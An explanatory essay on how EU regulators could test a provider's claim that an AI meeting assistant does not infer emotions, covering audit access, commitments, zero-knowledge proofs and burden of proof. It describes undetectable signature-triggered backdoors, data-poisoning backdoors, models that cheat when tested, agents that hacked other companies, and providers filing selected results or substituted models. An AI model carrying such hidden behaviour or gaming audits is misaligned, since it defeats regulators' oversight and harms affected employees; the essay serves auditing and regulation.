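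One result applies to classifiers from any training procedure. It assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption. A dishonest developer adds a check for a digital signature to the classifier. An input with a valid signature triggers the hidden behaviour, and all other inputs produce the normal output. Without the signing key, no efficient tester can find even one input on which the altered and original classifiers differ, where "efficient" means that the computation required grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

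This guarantee applies to testers who can only submit inputs and read outputs. Someone who inspects the classifier's parameters might notice the signature check, although they still could not trigger it.

The other result covers testers who can see all the parameters and the training data, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved it only for two simple kinds of network, not for large language models. One has a single layer of cosine units with random weights, and the proof assumes certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. The other has a single layer of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero, and the proof assumes it is hard to find a faint pattern hidden in random data. In both cases, the developer tampers only with the random numbers used in training.

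Kaneko (2026) shows in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that if an attacker installs a backdoor's trigger rule only through the labels of manipulated training examples, then training the model amounts to learning the rule from those examples. A defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples could learn it the same way. In experiments on four language models, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and remained impossible for the defender to reconstruct. However, the defender first needs examples of inputs that trigger the backdoor, and the proof covers reconstructing the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

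These theorems matter most when a regulator suspects the developer of cheating. A developer could, in principle, build an assistant that reports employees' moods only to managers whose requests carry a secret signature. Ordinary tests would never trigger this feature, so the regulator would have to check how the developer built the model, including where its random numbers came from, or find the feature by some means other than testing.

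An honest provider has no reason to add a secret key, and ordinary training is extremely unlikely to produce a working signature check by accident. If an honest provider's assistant infers irritation, it does so from the way people normally speak, so tests on normal speech have a fair chance of revealing the inference, though the theorems don't guarantee that they will. The theorems also matter to an honest provider that buys its model from a supplier it doesn't trust, like the bank in Goldwasser and colleagues' example that hires another company to train its loan classifier.

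### When a result expires

A negative result applies to the model, instructions, languages and people in the test. Any of these can change within weeks. peralice published evidence that models often keep cheating when they are obviously being tested, and four days later wrote about an exception, Fable 5.2.

The detection rate can also change when the model changes. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes that the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is substantially less useful for monitoring than that of earlier models. A method that reads this reasoning could find most planted inferences in an older model but miss them in Astra. The provider therefore has to repeat both the planted tests and the search for natural inferences whenever it changes models.

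Changing the prompt can affect a model's behavior as much as changing the model, as adding details about a real employer did in Karvonen and Marks's hiring study. The provider's results for full-length minutes may therefore not hold when a customer asks for shorter ones.

Results for one language may not carry over to another either. In Mandarin, pitch distinguishes words as well as expressing emotion, so a model could process tone of voice differently than in English. Results may also not carry over to a new group of users who speak the same language. For example, a provider might test the assistant with office workers and then sell it to hospitals, where people may be more tired and speak more abruptly.

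Repeating every test after every small update would be expensive, but a quick check gives a weaker limit than the original tests did. If the provider tests 300 new conversations after an update and detects nothing, the 95% limit for the new version is 1%, even with a perfect method. The 3,000 older conversations can lower that figure only if the provider has good reason to believe that the update did not affect the inference. Anthropic's *Risk Report* uses experience with earlier models in this way, but it also lists as a limitation of its argument that models' abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as models grow.

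## What a regulator can check and what a developer can file

A regulator has reason to be cautious about a negative result, because the provider chose the tests, ran them and decided which results to report. How much the regulator can check independently depends on which authority is responsible and what access it can demand.

### Who supervises the assistant

The AI Act divides supervision between national market surveillance authorities, which check products sold in their own countries, and the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. *Article 75*, in the Commission's online edition of the amended Act, makes the AI Office solely responsible for most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general model. The AI Office would supervise a meeting assistant that OpenAI built on its own model and sold, while a national authority would supervise one that a start-up built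 on OpenAI's model. In both cases, a national authority would supervise an employer that uses the assistant, unless the employer belongs to the same corporate group as the provider.

Some countries divide the work further. In Denmark, the digital agency supervises the ban on emotion recognition and the data protection authority supervises the ban on biometric categorisation, according to Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*. A start-up whose assistant inferred anger and religion from voices would have to deal with both authorities.

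The European Commission's *Article 74* applies the EU's general law on product checks to AI systems. That law lets national authorities demand documents and technical information, make unannounced inspections, and buy products under a false identity to test them. They can also do this remotely. An official could therefore subscribe to the assistant as a small company, play it recordings of calm and irritated actors, and compare the minutes without the provider knowing.

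The Act gives national authorities full access to documentation and to training and test data only for high-risk systems. They can get such a system's source code only if they need it to check that the system meets the high-risk requirements and other tests have not settled the question. They can also ask the AI Office for information about an underlying model made by another company, but only when investigating a high-risk system.

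Emotion recognition is classed as high-risk where it is legal. But a provider that denies its assistant recognises emotions also denies that the assistant is high-risk on that ground. A national authority may therefore have to find signs of the inference from outside before it can demand the material most likely to reveal it. The general product law partly solves this problem, though it is unclear how much of a general model a demand for "technical information" covers.

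The AI Office has broader powers over the systems it supervises. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*, added by the 2026 amendments, lets it enter premises, copy records, question staff and appoint outside auditors. The Office can also order a provider to keep data and give the Office access to a system, whether or not the system is high-risk. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the Office to investigate, and the Office must say within four months whether it will.

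### Access to general models

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to enforce the Act's rules on general models. *Article 91* lets it demand documents and other information from a model's provider. If these are not enough to judge compliance, or if the Commission is investigating EU-wide risks, *Article 92* lets it evaluate the model itself.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies what access the European Commission can request for such an evaluation. This includes the model's weights (its parameters), its source code, the computers that run it, and the ability to "inspect and modify the system state" while using the model. The regulation does not mention activations, but that phrase appears to cover both probes and causal interventions. The Commission can request access to everything the provider's own employees can access. It can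 also make the provider switch off logging, so that the provider cannot learn which recordings the evaluators used.

These powers fit the two bans imperfectly because the bans apply to systems, while a model evaluation concerns the duties of model providers or systemic risks. *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the Commission counts threats to fundamental rights among those risks. A very widely used model that sorted people by race might pose such a risk, but one meeting assistant probably would not. If the AI Office investigated the assistant as a system, it would have to rely on its power to order "access", and a provider could dispute whether that includes activations.

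According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), a provider of a general model that breaks its duties faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, and refusing a request for information is itself an offence. Giving an authority misleading information about a system can bring a fine of up to 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. A provider that omits an unfavourable probe result when an authority asks for all its tests therefore takes a separate legal risk, even if the assistant turns out to be lawful.

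Staffing may limit the Commission more than the law does. Its evaluation unit had 36 people in July 2026 (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and McNeil reports that the AI Office was adding 38 people. In AISI's auditing game, specialists misjudged three of five models even after 240 person-hours. The AI Office could not investigate many products that thoroughly, so it will often depend on what providers file.

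### What regulators have done so far

*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first formal requests to model providers to 24 August 2026. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) gives the date as 1 September and describes requests to more than 30 companies about safety, security and copyright.

The AI Office is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents hacked other companies, in what Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes as the first enforcement test of the EU's AI rules. Constantin's *AI must remain under human direction* (2026) notes that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such conduct.

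No authority appears to have announced a case under the AI Act about emotion recognition or biometric categorisation by early December 2026. The closest announcement is Digitaliseringsstyrelsen's *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet* (2026), which announced that Denmark had finished its first inspections for prohibited practices, in telemarketing and other industries. Call centres are an obvious place to look for emotion recognition, but the agency also supervises four other bans.

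An older precedent comes from data protection law. In 2022, Hungary's data protection authority fined a bank 250 million forints (roughly €650,000) for using AI to analyse recordings of helpline calls, including the callers' emotions. Because that system was built to assess emotions, the authority did not have to decide whether an inference nobody asked for counts.

Providers also have no official test to pass. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) explains that only harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, create a legal presumption of compliance. By October 2026 the Commission had requested none for general models, and only one had appeared for high-risk systems, on quality management. A provider therefore has to design and defend its own tests for unasked inferences.

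### Which claims each level of access can test

| Access | What an outsider can do | Claims it helps to test |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Ask questions and send paired recordings | Safeguard; can refute inability and non-use |
| Output probabilities | Measure small differences and see likely answers that the model did not give | The same, with fewer recordings |
| Activations, read only | Use probes and decoders | Can refute non-occurrence |
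| Activations, with editing | Change the estimate and watch the output | Non-use |
| Weights | Retrain the model and run any test in private | Inability, and all the others |
| Training data and records | See what the developer trained the model to do | None alone, but shows whether other tests are sound |

Seeing the model's output probabilities can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose a tester asks the assistant whether Ana objected, and the probability of "yes" is 82% for the calm recording and 77% for the sharp one. A tester who sees these probabilities needs to play each recording only once, while one who sees only the answers would have to play each about 500 times before the margin of error shrank to the size of the 5-point difference.

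Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need access to more than a model's outputs. Auditors who see only outputs can miss failures that rare inputs trigger, and they often can't explain the failures they find. With access to the weights, they can search for such inputs systematically, examine activations and fine-tune the model. The researchers also want auditors to see documents, training data and the developer's own test results. They suggest protecting trade secrets by letting auditors run any analysis through a secure interface without downloading the weights.

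The argument is strongest for the non-occurrence claim, because an estimate that never changes an answer cannot be detected from outside the model. For other claims, the evidence is more mixed. In the audits by Sheshadri and colleagues and by Cywiński and colleagues, the best tools did not read activations, but they needed more access than a chat window provides. A regulator who can't get the weights should therefore at least ask for a way to make the model continue any text the regulator supplies.

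Training records can show that the developer trained the assistant never to mention employees' moods, which would be a reason to distrust a decoder made from a copy of that assistant. These records are easy to overlook because they don't directly test any claim.

### Favourable tests and substituted models

A provider can mislead a regulator with real results by filing only the most favorable ones. Suppose the assistant makes an unasked inference in 0.4% of conversations. A set of 1,000 conversations then has only a 1.8% chance of containing no such inferences. But a provider that tests 40 such sets has a 52% chance of getting at least one with no such inferences, and could file that set alone as evidence that the rate is below 0.3%.

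Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara showed in *Faking Fairness via Stealthily Biased Sampling* (2020) that such selection can be hard to detect. A company that discriminates can choose and publish a sample of its decisions that looks fair but closely resembles the full data in other respects. A regulator who compares the two statistically may notice nothing unusual.

The provider can also submit a different model from the one customers get. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. For a public chatbot ranking in April 2025, Meta submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned to please human judges. It released a different version for download.

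Two versions of a model can differ without anyone intending it. Companies often compress models to save money, and a compressed copy might treat irritated voices differently from the original. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compared the outputs of 31 commercial services running Llama models with those of the weights Meta had published. Eleven services gave detectably different distributions of answers.

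Choosing questions carefully offers limited protection against a provider that manipulates its answers. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) proved that if a company's model is flexible enough to fit any data, no strategy for choosing questions estimates properties such as equal treatment of groups better than random sampling does. Large models are nearly that flexible. A regulator should therefore draw test recordings at random from a large collection, keep them secret and send them through an ordinary customer account.

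### Commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

A cryptographic commitment can tie a filing to one specific model. The provider runs the model's weight file through a hash function, which produces a short string of characters, and gives the string to the regulator. Changing even one weight would change the string, and finding another file with the same string is practically impossible. Computing the string takes minutes even for a very large model.

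The provider first commits to the weights, the system's settings and a written plan listing every test it will run. The regulator chooses the secret recordings only after that, so the provider can't adapt the assistant to them. The regulator later inspects the weights, checks that they match the string, reruns some recordings and compares the results with those from the customer account. The outputs may not match exactly because of rounding and deliberate randomness, so the comparison has to be statistical.

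This protocol exposes a substituted model and makes it hard to hide unfavourable results from planned tests. But a provider can still run tests in secret before it writes the plan. A start-up that rents its model over the internet also has no weights to commit to, so it can only name the version it uses and get its supplier to promise not to change it.

With a zero-knowledge proof, a provider can prove a statement about its model without revealing the weights. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) proved that a committed model with 13 billion parameters had computed a given output correctly. Each proof took less than 15 minutes to produce and was smaller than 200 kilobytes. At that speed, proofs for 2,000 pairs of recordings would take about 1,000 hours of processor time. If the time grows in proportion to model size, a model with a trillion parameters would need about 77,000 hours. A large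 company could afford that much computing for a single audit, but producing proofs is far too slow to do for every answer the assistant gives.

*Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) goes further with a method in which a developer commits to its training data and weights, proves that training on those data produced those weights, and then proves the result of any calculation an auditor requests. The paper demonstrates the method on image classifiers and simple recommendation systems, which are much smaller than current general models.

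In principle, the auditor could request a probe for irritation, and a zero-knowledge proof would show that the provider had calculated the probe's score correctly. It would not show that the probe could detect irritation or that the recordings resembled real meetings, and a negative result is more open to doubt on those two points. Regulators who can demand the weights under a duty of confidentiality will usually find it simpler to inspect them. Zero-knowledge proofs would be more useful to employers and trade unions, which cannot demand the weights.

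### Assessors inside the companies

Some companies now let outside evaluators work inside them. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. It compared them to the examiners that bank supervisors station in large banks. Anthropic can't veto the METR staff's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

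OpenAI followed in November with agreements described in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Its four assessors are METR, Transluce, the interpretability company Goodfire, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Even narrow redactions can matter a great deal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* had to leave out most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic believed it could help other developers advance faster. If a company similarly redacted how an assessor's probe worked, readers would know the assessor's verdict on whether the model makes inferences it wasn't asked to make, but they could not judge the test. The regulator should therefore receive the unredacted version.

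Neither company set up its arrangement to enforce the bans on inferences, and assessors would check compliance with the bans only if their scope allowed it. Their contracts could also count against them in official work, where they may seem the least independent even though they know a company's models best. When the Commission appoints an expert to evaluate a model, its implementing regulation requires it to consider the expert's contracts with that provider or any other over at least the previous 12 months.

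### A filing for the meeting assistant

The Act doesn't require the provider of a meeting assistant to get approval before selling it, so the provider would usually file in response to a regulator's request. It is still wise to prepare the filing early, because the Commission may give the provider of a general model as little as 21 days to reply to preliminary findings, in at most 50 pages plus annexes of evidence. A provider could hardly hire actors, record 2,000 scenes and analyse them in that time.

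Engineers in industries such as railways and nuclear power present this kind of evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that links each claim to its evidence and assumptions. The table shows one, with invented numbers, for a version of the assistant that passes only cleaned transcripts to the model that writes the minutes.

| Part | What the provider files |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model that writes the minutes receives no usable information about how employees sound, and the assistant does not report emotions inferred from their voices. |
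| Evidence: design | Code and network records show that only the transcript reaches the model. |
| Evidence: transcripts | The best text classifier distinguished sharp from calm recordings of identical words 50.6% of the time in 4,000 transcripts, with a margin of about 1.5 points. |
| Evidence: requests | Testers tried 1,000 times to learn who sounded annoyed. The assistant declined or relied only on what people had said. |
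| Assumptions | Point (f) covers only biometric data. The actors speak much as employees do. Customers cannot restore the tags and timestamps that the provider removed. |
| Monitoring | The provider commits to each release, repeats the transcript test whenever the speech recognition program changes, investigates complaints, and withdraws the claim if the classifier exceeds 53%. |

A sceptical regulator should accept this filing after two checks. The 50.6% is an average, so a few transcripts could still clearly reveal a speaker's tone. The regulator should therefore request and read every pair of transcripts that differ. It should also play its own recordings to a copy of the assistant that it bought anonymously. Neither check requires access to the model's activations, which is a major advantage of this design for an authority with few specialists.

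Acceptance of the filing depends on the first assumption. If a court decides that point (f) also covers emotions inferred from words, the filing fails, because the model can still infer from "I'm fed up with always getting this job" that Ana is annoyed. The provider should state this dependence so that the regulator knows when to reopen the case.

Suppose the provider instead uses a model that processes audio directly, and files the claim "the assistant does not use employees' emotions". A probe found information about irritation in the activations, so the provider dropped the non-occurrence claim. In 8,000 pairs of English recordings, irritation changed the share of objections in the minutes by 0.2 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Patching calm scores into the irritated recordings made no clear difference.

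The regulator should narrow this claim to what the provider tested: in English, under the standard instructions, irritation changes the share of recorded objections by less than one percentage point. The evidence does not cover German meetings, half-page minutes or the tone in which the assistant describes Ana. The regulator could require tests of these before allowing such uses. It could also fairly ask why an assistant that writes minutes needs to hear tone of voice, since the provider could remove most of the uncertainty by switching to transcripts.

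A third provider might claim that its model "cannot infer emotions" because it refuses to name them and a probe found nothing. The regulator should reject this filing outright. Refusals show only that the model has a safeguard, and one probe that finds nothing is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability. To test its claim, the provider can fine-tune the model on recordings labelled by emotion and report whether it still fails to infer them.

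Monitoring after release is harder than it looks in the table, because the provider would have to watch conversations between employees. For the ban on intimate deepfakes, the European Parliament and Council suggest that providers who keep control of a system, for instance by offering it through a website, could track and report misuse in line with privacy law. The meeting assistant's provider could count each customer's blocked questions about mood without storing the meetings. If one employer's managers ask 200 such questions in a month, the provider has good reason to investigate.

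### Who should have to prove it

Under the ordinary rules, an authority must prove a breach to fine a provider. Defenders of this rule point out that the fines are large enough to resemble criminal penalties, for which EU law presumes innocence. They also argue that nobody can prove that a large model never makes an inference. If providers had to prove this, the ban would in effect cover every model that processes speech, although the Commission's guidelines allow general-purpose systems that can recognise emotions. Unlike large companies, start-ups often could not afford the tests.

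Those who would put the burden of proof on the provider argue that nobody else has the evidence. Ana can't know that the assistant left out her objection because of her tone, and a national authority may be unable to see the activations. Data protection law already requires organisations to be able to show that they comply, and the European Data Protection Board applies this to claims that a model is anonymous. The provider also chose the design and can choose another that makes the proof easier.

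EU discrimination law splits the burden of proof, a compromise that suits this problem well. An employee who alleges discrimination must first establish facts that suggest it, and her employer must then prove that it did not discriminate. Under the same rule, the authority would have to show with paired recordings that the assistant's minutes differ between calm and irritated speakers, which it can do from outside. The provider would then have to prove that volume, speed or transcription errors explain the difference, which requires access that only it has.

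Under this rule, the authority could not establish the first fact it needs if an inference never affects an output. This gap matters little if the law permits such inferences, as it probably does. If a court held that the law prohibits them, the authority would need to prove a different first fact, such as that the model takes in employees' voices directly. The provider would then have to prove what happens inside the model.
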